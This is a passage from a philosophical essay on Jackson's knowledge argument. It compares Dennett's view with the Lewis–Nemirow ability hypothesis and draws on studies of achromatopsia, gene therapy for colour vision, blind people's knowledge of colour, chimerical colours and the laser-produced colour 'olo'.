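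Cath suggests that no single ability is always necessary for knowing what an experience is like. We associate this knowledge with a cluster of abilities, and how many we require depends on our interests at the time. Imagining is probably the most important, because people can do it at will and use it to decide whether they want the experience again, whereas they can recognise an experience only when they are having it.

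This theory is weaker than the one Lewis and Nemirow proposed, but it fits the cases better. It allows that people with aphantasia know what red looks like, and that Montero and someone who can vividly recall a pain differ in how much they know. But it no longer implies that Mary gains *only* abilities, so a physicalist who adopts it must also explain what she knows while looking at her first tomato.

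The abilities also do not seem to explain one kind of discovery. Stoljar argues that the novelty of Mary's experience is incidental to the knowledge argument, and that equally persuasive examples need not involve a new experience. Marianna's story illustrates the problem. Before she goes outside, she can already imagine, remember and recognise blue as well as anyone, so she gains none of Lewis's abilities when she finds out that the sky looks that way to other people. A physicalist can say that she was missing a physical fact about herself, since she could have learned from a scan of her own brain which slide affects her as the sky affects others. But this explains her discovery by missing information, and it would work just as well if the ability hypothesis were false.

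## What do studies of real colour vision and real judgements add?

No experiment can settle what Mary would learn, because nobody has ever known everything physical about colour vision. But people who argue about her also rely on assumptions that researchers can check. Many assume that theory doesn't help someone who has never seen a colour, that seeing colour for the first time is a revelation, or that nobody could say how a colour would look before anyone had seen it.

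### A vision scientist who saw only greys

Knut Nordby was a Norwegian psychologist who researched vision and had never seen a colour. He had achromatopsia, an inherited condition in which the cones do not work. Cones are the retinal cells that let people see colour and see in bright light. Nordby saw with his rods, which most people rely on only in the dark. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat* (1990), he reports that red looked nearly black to him, blue and green mid-grey, and yellow light grey.

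He had thoroughly studied the physics of colour and the physiology of the colour receptors, but wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Reading about the meanings of colours in the history of art had not helped either.

Nordby was good at working out what colour things were. At his primary school the teacher displayed the vowels in red and the consonants in black, and he could see no difference until one dark autumn morning, when someone turned on the lights and the vowels became dark grey. He memorised the colours of his clothes, and learned that glass which looked very dark to him was usually cobalt blue. Some people came to believe that he could see colours. His is a real case of someone identifying colours from their side effects, as Dennett's Mary does with the banana, but by his own account he did not learn from this what colours are like.

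Two colleagues once gave Nordby a harder test. He suspected that he could detect slight differences between the coloured lights in their apparatus, so they let him try any trick he liked to guess the colour while they changed the lights to defeat it. By the end of the day he had done no better than chance. This result is not evidence against Dennett's story because Mary, unlike Nordby, has working cones. Blue and yellow would affect her brain differently even at the same brightness, so she would have reactions to notice that Nordby never had.

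Nordby's account of his own understanding is more relevant. It counts against the view that a good scientific education is enough to know what red is like. Dennett does not hold that view, and Nordby knew only what a specialist could know in 1990. Nordby also could not easily judge how much he was missing, because he had no experience of colour to compare with his theoretical knowledge. A better test would be to give someone like him colour vision and then ask how much they had been missing.

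### First colours

Researchers have since come close to doing this, though with patients who were not vision scientists. McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied three adults and a child who had received a working copy of their defective gene in one eye. Standard clinical tests found no sign of colour vision. But DeMarco recounts in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* that one patient sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said that it looked "glowing", and asked what colour it was.

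The team designed three more sensitive tests and compared each patient's treated eye with the untreated one.

| Test | Task | Result with the treated eye |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness | Judge how light or dark various colours look | Little change for the adults, but red looked lighter to the child |
| Detection | Find a coloured stripe among grey stripes of varying brightness | All four found red, one also found yellow, and another found yellow and cyan |
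| Search | Find a red circle among grey circles | Slow, and slower still when there were more grey circles |

None of the patients could find the red stripe with the untreated eye. In the search test, people with normal vision spot the red circle at once, no matter how many grey ones surround it. McKyton told DeMarco that the team did not yet know whether the patients could tell colours apart.

The adults often admitted that they had no suitable words for how red looked. When the researchers pressed them, they said that it glowed differently, shone, or seemed to lie on a different plane from the background, according to the paper as quoted in ScienceAlert's *People With Complete Color Blindness Given Their First Sight of Color*. According to the same paper, they "did not open their eyes after the surgery with a feeling of a miracle".

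The woman with the bedspread did what most people expect Mary to do. She saw red, noticed something new and had to ask what it was. Dennett can answer that nobody had taught her which reactions to look for. He would say that the adults couldn't find words because they had too many reactions to list, whereas his opponents would say that they had experienced a quality no list could convey. Both explanations fit what the patients said.

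The lack of any miracle is only a small reason to doubt Graham and Horgan's confidence that Mary's daughter would be "surprised and delighted", because the treatment restored so little. Results elsewhere have also been uneven. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a 2024 review, describes a trial in which 6 of 23 participants showed some improvement in colour vision. In *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2025) tested seven patients treated between the ages of 8 and 16. After treatment, most had cone signals in the visual cortex and could use them to detect patterns they could not see before. The researchers tested the colour vision of two of these patients more closely, and the two differed in both their scores and what they experienced.

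### Would a black-and-white room work?

These results bear on an old doubt about whether Jackson's story could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two opposite worries. One, which it traces to a 1995 book by Evan Thompson, is that keeping Mary in black-and-white surroundings would not stop her having colour experiences. The other is that after years without colours she would be unable to see them when she got out.

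The gene therapy patients lend some support to the second worry. The biologist Michael Hoffmann and his team scanned 17 people with achromatopsia and found no activity in the part of the visual cortex that normally handles signals from the centre of the retina, which has only cones. Hoffmann told DeMarco that this probably makes their vision harder to improve with treatment. McKyton wonders whether brain areas that usually process colour have taken on other functions in these patients.

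Mary's prospects seem better than theirs. Her cones have worked all her life, because white and grey light stimulate them too. In 2009, researchers used gene therapy to treat adult squirrel monkeys with red-green colour blindness. According to ScienceAlert, the monkeys could pick out a red disc from a grey background before treatment, but not a green one. Afterwards they could pick out both. An adult brain can evidently make some use of a new colour signal, at least if it already has others.

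If growing up in the room left Mary's brain unable to process colour, she would learn nothing from seeing a ripe tomato, but for a reason that has nothing to do with physicalism. Jackson's supporters could then change the story. The encyclopedia suggests a Mary who is born unable to see colours and whose doctors later give her normal vision, as gene therapists are trying to do for real patients. It adds that a thought experiment may not need to be compatible with vision science. That seems right, because Jackson's argument does not depend on whether anyone could raise a child in such a room.

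### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He supposed that such a person might learn to call marigolds yellow but think that "yellow" referred to their texture. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have tested how much people blind from birth understand about colour.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. One task was to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, first by shape, then by skin texture and then by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then compared the blind group's pattern with that of the sighted people in the laboratory. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect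 agreement), the match was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people consistently put pigs with flamingos, and polar bears with sheep and swans, but blind people's piles showed no such groups.

Sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words, and mostly used the same few words. If blind people had learned about animals by memorising descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works well for shape, since most birds are shaped alike, but knowing a pig's or a flamingo's kind and habitat doesn't reveal that it is pink.

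In its next study, published in 2021, the group asked about principles instead of individual facts. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), the researchers asked blind and sighted people what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two objects of that kind were to be the same colour. The two groups sometimes disagreed about the colour, but gave very similar answers to the other questions. Even when a blind person said that polar bears were black, they explained sensibly that black fur would absorb heat and keep the bears warm. Barratt, in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, adds that blind people made much the same inferences as sighted people about entirely new objects, and that they almost certainly owe this understanding to language.

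Locke was therefore too pessimistic about how much blind people could understand. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that blind adults know that red is more like orange than blue. This is some encouragement for Dennett, who thinks philosophers habitually underestimate what people can learn about colour without seeing it.

But everything these studies tested concerns how colours relate to one another, what causes them and what they are for. Chalmers would count all of it as structure and dynamics, and expect a blind person to be able to learn it. None of the questions was about what yellow looks like, and it is hard to think of one that would be without assuming an answer to the dispute. On Dennett's view, a long enough series of questions like those in the studies would eventually cover the look of yellow, which Chalmers would deny.

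### Colours that a theory predicted

In 2005 the philosopher Paul Churchland used a model of the visual system to predict colour sensations that people had almost certainly never had. In the model, which the psychologists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson developed, signals from the cones pass to *opponent cells*. Each kind of opponent cell registers the balance between two opposites: red and green, blue and yellow, or light and dark. Churchland identifies a colour sensation with a particular combination of activity in the three kinds of cell.

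Ordinary surfaces produce only some of the combinations that the cells are capable of. But the cells tire, so after someone stares at one colour for a while, the balance swings briefly towards its opposite. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the light–dark cells range from −10 for black to 10 for white, and the blue–yellow cells from −10 for blue to 10 for yellow. Black velvet normally gives −10 and 0. If you first stare at something blue, the blue–yellow cells may swing to 4, so the velvet gives −10 and 4, which should look like a yellow as dark as black. No surface could look like that to rested eyes, because a surface has to reflect some light to look yellow. Similarly, an orange afterimage on an orange surface should produce what Churchland calls "hyperbolic orange", which is more orange than any surface.

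In *Chimerical Colors*, Churchland (2007) offers these predictions as an answer to people who say that neuroscientists only match brain states to already familiar sensations, and so learn nothing about what the sensations are like. He includes colour plates so that readers can produce the sensations and check the predictions.

Mandik based the example of Hyperbolic Mary on this theory. Mary and Larry have both seen all the usual colours, but only Mary knows the theory. According to Alter, Mandik expects hyperbolic orange to surprise Larry more than Mary. Larry would never have guessed that such a colour was possible, so Mandik thinks we should be equally wary of relying on introspection to say that nobody could know what red is like before seeing it. Alter allows that Mandik may be right about this, but denies that Jackson's argument depends on it.

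But hyperbolic Mary has an advantage over Jackson's Mary. She can predict that the velvet will look yellowish because she has seen yellow and knows which activity goes with it. Jackson's Mary knows from experience only the looks that go with activity in the light–dark cells. She could use the model to work out the numbers for hyperbolic orange and predict that people would call it orange, but the model alone would not connect those numbers with a look she already knew. Churchland's success shows that a theory of the brain can help people predict how colours they have never seen will look, if they have already seen some others.

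### A colour from a laser

In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) produced a new colour more directly. People with normal vision have three kinds of cone, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. In ordinary life M cones never respond alone, because any light that stimulates them also stimulates S or L cones. The team tried to stimulate only the M cones.

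The team first mapped between one and two thousand cones in each viewer's retina and recorded the type of each. They then tracked the eye's movements and fired about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light per second at chosen cones. The viewer saw a small coloured square slightly to one side of where they were looking. The aim was imperfect, and the team estimated that only a third of the absorbed light went to the targeted cones.

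The researchers had predicted that a signal mostly from M cones would produce a colour outside the natural range, which they named "olo". They also expected the square to return to the laser's ordinary colour if they deliberately aimed each dose two cones off target. Five viewers made 222 colour matches, and both predictions held. Viewers had to dilute olo with white before it matched the nearest light of a single wavelength, and such light gives the most saturated colours in nature. Three of the five were co-authors who knew the purpose of the study, though not which condition they were seeing.

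The researchers predicted how strongly each kind of cone would respond, and therefore where olo would lie on a chart of colours, but they had to ask viewers how it looked. Viewers called it "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for the closest single-wavelength lights. Even the matches did not settle its exact hue, because adding white to a colour can shift its apparent hue as well as dilute it.

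Dennett could say that the team had to ask only because their science was incomplete, and that a finished neuroscience would have predicted every word and every rating. A supporter of Jackson could accept this and still say that someone who had predicted the word "teal" would not know how olo looks until they saw it. Most of us can get a rough idea of olo from the description, but only because we have seen blue-green things. In this respect, we are more like Hume's man with the missing shade than like Mary.

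Fong and colleagues suggest using their method to send a red-green colour-blind person's brain the signals it would receive from a third type of cone, which would come closer to Mary's case. Unlike the squirrel monkeys, this person could describe the result. If the volunteer were also a vision scientist, they could write down beforehand how they expected the new colours to look. A wrong prediction would not refute Dennett, since the volunteer would not know everything. If the prediction were right, Jackson's supporters could still ask how much of it came from the colours the volunteer could already see.

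### Counting intuitions

In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 82% of respondents answered, as Jackson does, that Mary, in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. The result held across a range of demographic groups.

This is good evidence that people outside philosophy make the same judgement. It also supports Chalmers's claim that most people share the intuition that Dennett has to explain away. But the answer given by the 82% is compatible with physicalism, since Lewis, Conee and Loar, all physicalists, would have given it too. Of the physicalist replies to Jackson, the survey counts most directly against Dennett's.

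How much the survey result counts against Dennett depends on whether the respondents were in a position to know. Most people think it unlikely that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday, although the chance is slightly better than even. A survey on that question would measure how people think about birthdays. We could show by calculation that the majority was wrong, but nobody can do the corresponding calculation for Mary. The count of answers also doesn't show whether the 82% imagined her knowing everything, as Dennett insists they should, or merely a great deal. Researchers could ask respondents what they had supposed Mary to know, and check whether those who had thought harder about "everything" answered differently.

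## Where do Dennett and the ability theorists agree, and where do they part?

In 1991 Dennett named eight philosophers, including Lewis and Nemirow, who he thought were wrong to imagine Mary making a discovery on her release. Lewis had in effect rejected Dennett's answer eight years earlier, when he wrote that physicalists could not "credibly claim" that lessons in physics and physiology would teach people the taste of Vegemite. So each side thinks the other is wrong about Mary, but they agree about nearly everything else. When Dennett explains how a robot could find out what red is like, the robot ends up with something very like Lewis's abilities.

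### Common ground

Lewis and Dennett both deny that there is any phenomenal information. Each accepts what believers in qualia say about experience as long as causes and effects can explain it. When believers insist on something more, Lewis, like Dennett, denies that it exists ("Now we must turn eliminative").

Dennett and the ability theorists also agree more than one might expect about what Mary knows in her room. Stoljar points out that Lewis thought she could already say what type of experience she would have on first seeing red. For Lewis, anyone who thinks she can't has missed the point of the knowledge argument. Dennett's Mary, who has written down in advance how seeing blue will affect her, has a very detailed answer of this kind.

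Lewis and Dennett also agree that Mary could know what seeing red is like without having seen it. Lewis allowed that the traces an experience leaves could be produced in some other way, and Dennett that a bolt of lightning might happen to put her brain in the state that seeing red would have.

| Question | Dennett | Lewis and Nemirow |
|---|---|---|
| Does Mary gain any knowledge on her release? | No | Yes, in the form of abilities |
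| Could lessons alone teach her what red is like? | Yes, if she knew everything physical | No, at least for people as they are |
| Is there phenomenal information? | No | No |
| What is knowing what seeing red is like? | Knowing every reaction that red would cause in oneself, or being disposed to react in those ways | Being able to imagine the experience and, for Lewis, to recognise and remember it |
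| What does each side have to explain away? | Nearly everyone's conviction that Mary learns something | The impression that she learns a fact |

The two sides differ in how much of ordinary opinion they want to keep. As Stoljar notes, Lewis gave up only part of our ordinary idea of experience, and wrote of the physicalist who does this, "see how much he eliminates and how much he retains". Dennett thinks that some ordinary concepts are "illusion-generators", and when people complain that his view is counterintuitive, he answers that nobody promised a "blandly intuitive" theory of consciousness. This helps explain why Lewis tries to accommodate the judgement that Mary gains something, while Dennett tries to talk people out of it.

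### State B and Lewis's abilities

Locked RoboMary cannot put any colour into her colour registers, but she works out how to get from state A to state B, the state that seeing a red tomato would normally cause. Dennett calls state B a "dispositional state", and he calls the matching state that lightning produces in Swamp Mary "the competence state". A competence is an ability, so we can check state B against the abilities on Lewis's lists:

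- *Recognising red.* She has this ability once the lock is off, because she has stored the code that a red tomato would have left behind.
- *Predicting her own behaviour.* She can do this too, but by running her model. Lewis meant predictions that people make by imagining the experience.
- *Remembering red.* She has no experience of red to remember. Lewis can do without this ability.
- *Imagining red.* She cannot do this, because the lock covers the registers she uses for imagining as well as for seeing.

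On Nemirow's definition, Locked RoboMary does not know what seeing red is like. One might reply that she has the ability to imagine red and the lock only stops her using it, as handcuffs stop a pianist playing. But in that sense she had the ability before she entered state B, because she already knew the code for red and needed only an unlocked register to put it in. Moving from A to B gave her new reactions and a way to recognise red, but no new ability to imagine it.

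Dennett mentions a way to supply what is missing. Once RoboMary has finished the model of herself, she can use it as a substitute for her locked colour system. She could then presumably picture a tomato as red, but the lock was meant to prevent that. The unlocked RoboMary, who colours in her black-and-white pictures whenever she likes, fits the ability hypothesis better, though she has given herself colour experiences in the process.

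So state B only partly matches Lewis's abilities. But Dennett explains RoboMary's knowledge by the state she has put herself into, not by an additional truth she has learned, and Lewis and Nemirow would have little reason to object to that.

### A machine that makes its own templates

Lewis's pattern machine cannot turn its stored descriptions into templates, and Lewis sees no reason why it must have a "third faculty" for doing so. Dennett's RoboMary has this faculty, since she calculates what seeing red would have left in her and then installs it.

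Neither example is an objection to the other, since Lewis never denied that a machine could have the third faculty and Dennett never claimed that every machine would. Dennett and Lewis may therefore seem to disagree only about Mary's design, with Dennett assuming that she is built like RoboMary and Lewis suspecting that she is built like the pattern machine.

Imagine three machines with the same complete description of a pattern that none of them has been shown. (The example comes from neither philosopher.) Plain cannot make a template from the description, Ready can but hasn't yet, and Finished has made one. Dennett's view gives different answers about which machines know what the pattern looks like, depending on whether he thinks a full description is enough for this knowledge or the machine must also be in the right state.

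| Machine | Ability hypothesis | Dennett, if a description is enough | Dennett, if the right state is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | Yes | No |
| Ready | Debatable | Yes | Not yet |
| Finished | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Dennett thinks knowing requires the right state, he agrees with Lewis about Plain and Finished. They disagree only about which machine Mary resembles, which is a question about human brains. If he thinks a description is enough, they disagree about what counts as knowing, and would still disagree even if they knew exactly how Mary's brain worked.

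Dennett's writings support both interpretations. The 4,765-step proof would give Mary a description, and so would the list of differences between our ears and those of Bach's first listeners. But Locked RoboMary has a complete description before she enters state B, and Dennett credits her with the knowledge only afterwards. He called the distinction between deduction and other kinds of self-enlightenment extravagant, but what he should say about Plain depends on it.

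If a description is enough for knowing what something looks like, Plain knows exactly what the pattern looks like but fails to recognise it when it appears. That is odd, though perhaps not absurd. You may know a phone number by heart and not recognise the tune its keys play, although the digits determine every note. But in Dennett's banana story, Mary proves her knowledge by recognising a colour on sight, and the story would be much less persuasive if she had failed to recognise it and could only recite the banana's effects on her neurons. His examples fit better with the view that this knowledge requires being in the right state. That view also commits him to claiming, without evidence, that enough study would enable a human being to get into that state.

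### Did RoboMary learn something in her cell?

Dennett claims that Mary learns nothing *on her release*. RoboMary enters state B while still in her cell, so even if she gained something by doing so, she may gain nothing more when her colour cameras arrive. Dennett's conclusion holds in that narrow sense.

Dennett explains her knowledge by the adjustments she made in the cell, so they must have given her something, but it is harder to say what. She already knew all the physical facts, so if she gained a new fact, the physical facts were not all the facts, and Jackson was right. The remaining possibility is that she gained abilities, which is what Lewis and Nemirow say.

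Dennett could accept this without changing much of his position. He would still be a physicalist who denies that there is phenomenal information, and he could still insist that a sufficiently well-informed and well-equipped Mary would feel no surprise at the sight of a tomato. But he would have to give up the claim that knowing everything physical already amounts to knowing what red is like, and say only that it makes it possible to find out. A Mary with all the facts and no third faculty would then gain something when she left her room, as Lewis says.

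Dennett might reply that nobody with such a handicap really knows everything physical, since someone who knew everything about her own brain would also know how to change it. But knowing how to change something is different from being able to change it. Mary may be unable to change her neurons without instruments, and if she used them, she would be giving herself the experience.

### What is left of the claim about lessons?

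RoboMary is also a problem for Lewis, who wrote that lessons cannot impart the abilities to imagine and recognise an experience. She gets at least some of these abilities by studying. Lewis might answer that her lessons gave her only information, and that her power to rewrite her own memory turned it into abilities. But someone who folds a paper aeroplane from instructions also needs a power to turn information into action, and we still say the instructions taught them to fold it.

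So "cannot" is too strong, and Lewis should say that lessons do not give these abilities to creatures like us. This change does not weaken his defence of physicalism, which requires only that someone can lack an ability without lacking information. Plain is an example of that, regardless of what other machines can do.

The weaker claim, about human psychology, also needs qualifying, because people have at least part of a third faculty. As Conee's Martha illustrates, a description that mentions colours they already know can give them a new template. Mary's descriptions relate red to neurons, wavelengths and greys, and no one is known to have turned a description of that kind into an image of a colour. Nordby couldn't do it, but he lacked both working cones and a complete science of vision.

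The evidence favours Lewis on what people can actually learn from books, but we can infer little from it about someone who knew as much as Mary. Dennett can point out that Lewis's word "credibly" appeals to what we find believable, and that we are poor judges of what such a person could do.

### How Jackson changed sides

Jackson, whose argument both sides set out to answer, now agrees with parts of each. In *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2011), he recalled that *Epiphenomenal Qualia* began as a lunchtime talk, after psychologists at Monash University heard that he was one of the last dualists and asked him to explain why. He thought an honest dualist had to admit that qualia do nothing, and so were not guiding his pen as he wrote about them. He argued in 1982 that this was acceptable, but he came to see his defence as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity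 over common sense".

Jackson's reason for changing his mind was therefore close to Dennett's complaint about the gremlins. It convinced him that the knowledge argument contained a mistake, but for a while he was unsure what the mistake was. He noticed that people who called it obvious disagreed about what it was.

In *Mind and Illusion* (2003), Jackson says that any good physicalist reply must show how the nature of colour experience might follow a priori from the physical facts. He supports this with the example of heat. The motion of a gas's molecules explains everything the gas does. If it did not follow a priori that a gas with fast enough molecules is hot, he argues, we would have no reason to say that the gas has a temperature rather than that it only behaves as if it did. This requirement puts him with Lewis and Dennett against physicalists like Loar, who accept that nobody could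 deduce what red is like.

To meet the condition, Jackson adopts *representationalism*, the view that an experience represents the world as being a certain way, and that what the experience is like depends entirely on how it does so. He starts from the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that when we try to describe an experience, we end up describing what it seems to be an experience of. Jackson concludes that redness is a property the experience represents a tomato as having, not a property of the experience itself. Something can represent a property that nothing has, as a belief in fairies does. When he was a dualist, Jackson had looked for redness in the experience, found no place for it in physics, and concluded that physics was incomplete.

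Jackson also tries to explain why redness seems non-physical. Colour vision may have evolved to help animals find food, by picking up complicated relations between surfaces, light and backgrounds. We usually discover such relations slowly, by gathering a lot of information. The properties we take in at a glance are usually simple features of the object itself, such as its roundness. Because we see colours at a glance, they too seem like simple features of objects, but physics contains no simple features that match them. Dennett's explanation of the torn Jell-O box is similar, since in both cases a complicated physical property seems simple because we detect it easily.

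Beliefs represent things too, and believing that a tomato is red feels nothing like seeing it. According to Jackson, seeing differs from merely believing in five ways:

- It represents many things at once, including colour, shape, position and movement.
- These cannot come apart. A sentence can mention an object's colour and leave out its shape, but nothing can look coloured without looking extended.
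- It is immediate, unlike a belief that someone gets by reading marks on paper.
- It represents the object as affecting us from where it is.
- It has its own role in changing what we believe, even though we may reject what it tells us, as people do with a familiar optical illusion.

Jackson compares this with picturing a goal described in a football report. To form an image, you have to give the scorer a size, a shirt colour and a place on the pitch at once, and the more you fill in, the more it is like seeing. A state with all five features, he says, has its feel "for free". In her room Mary has only beliefs about red. When she leaves, she has a new kind of state, and knowing what that state is like is being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. If she thinks she has also found a new property in the world, she is mistaken. Jackson thus agrees with Lewis and Nemirow about Mary, but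 adds that he cannot see how anyone could have known they were right without representationalism.

A believer in qualia will ask why a state with the five features must feel like anything. Jackson's main support for this step is that it is intuitive, but he no longer accepts intuitive appeal as a good enough reason for dualism. In *Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?*, Alter separates Jackson's view that experiences are just representational states from his further view that representation can be explained physically. Jackson needs both, and someone who accepts that experiences represent things can still say, as Chalmers does, that physics explains only the kind of representation that robots share. *Jackson's apostasy* (2002) examines a shorter explanation that Jackson had published earlier, and concludes that his direct argument subtly begs the question and that he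 had not adequately explained the intuition away. *Mind and Illusion* gives a fuller account of the intuition, but Jackson's opponents can reasonably repeat both complaints.

Another difficulty is saying which property red things look to have. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes Jackson as joking that his answer depends on the day of the week. One answer is that a red thing looks strikingly similar to blood and different from the sky, closer to pink than to black, and apt to grab attention. Mary could certainly have learned all that from books, and people blind from birth know some of it. His other answer is that colour is a useful illusion and nothing has the property red things seem to have. If so, it is much less clear that Mary could have worked out what that property is, which raises Jackson's old question in a new form.

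Jackson has not gone back to dualism. In January 2023 he appeared on Mind Chat, a programme hosted by the philosophers Philip Goff and Keith Frankish, and said of the knowledge argument, "I no longer accept the argument". He added that physicalists still have to take it very seriously.

### What both views deny

Chalmers and other phenomenal realists, who think experiences have felt qualities beyond anything they do, make the same basic objection to Dennett and Lewis. They accept that Mary may gain abilities, and some accept that she could use her science to recognise colours. But they think she also finds something out, as Marianna does when she learns which colour the sky looks to other people. Several answers had seemed possible to her, and ruling out possibilities is what Lewis meant by gaining information.

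Dennett's best reply is that only one answer was possible, and that someone with all of Mary's knowledge could have identified it by noticing her own reactions. This reply depends on his theory that the look of a colour consists of those reactions.

Lewis can grant that Marianna gains information, but only physical information about herself that a brain scan could also have given her. This reply is better because it explains why she seems to learn something, rather than denying that she does. But it doesn't use the abilities, and it assumes that the physical facts settle what her experiences are like, which the realist denies.

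Some people say Mary learns that seeing red is like *this*, and Jackson replies that the word "this" has nothing suitable to refer to. Lewis does not need that claim. He can let "this" refer to Mary's brain state and still deny that pointing to it tells her anything her physical information left open.

### Holding both views at once

A physicalist could combine the two views. On this combined view, the physical facts settle what every experience is like, and a perfect reasoner could deduce it, as Dennett says. Knowing an experience in the usual way consists mostly in having abilities, as Lewis and Nemirow say. Whether study can produce those abilities depends on how the student's mind works. Jackson's later view is close to this, since he holds that all the properties of seeing red can in principle be deduced and that Mary still gains abilities when she sees red.

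The combined view implies that Mary could have the answer to what seeing red is like while still in her room, and come to know the experience only later. This may look inconsistent, because a Mary who has deduced everything about seeing red ought to know already what it is like. But Stoljar distinguishes two meanings of "what it is like". The phrase refers to the answer to a question when Mary wonders in her room what seeing red is like, and to a type of experience when she loves what it is like after her release.

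The combined view's claim about the answer is awkward because, as Cath objects, Mary still seems to be wondering even when a picture of the right brain state is in front of her. Someone who holds the combined view has to say that she would stop wondering if she really had deduced everything, and accept Dennett's explanation that we find this hard to believe because we imagine her knowing much less. Lewis's abilities then account for the further change when she sees the tomato. The two views are consistent, and each addresses a weakness in the other.

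If Mary's brain has no third faculty, Dennett would have to concede that she gains something on her release, and he could say only that she learns no new facts. Graham and Horgan's division between thin and thick materialism would also stop being useful, since whether Mary gained anything would depend on how her brain was built and not on which kind of physicalist was describing the case.

The combined view also needs a theory of what experiences are, because the abilities do not show that anyone could deduce what red is like from physical facts. Dennett's theory and Jackson's sometimes give different results. If someone who hated their first beer comes to love it, Dennett would say that it now tastes different to them, because their reactions have changed. For Jackson, the taste has changed only if they now represent the beer differently, although he allows that how much we dislike a pain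 may be part of how it feels. A supporter of the combined view could leave this question open, since Mary's books would cover both the drinker's reactions and what their brain represents.
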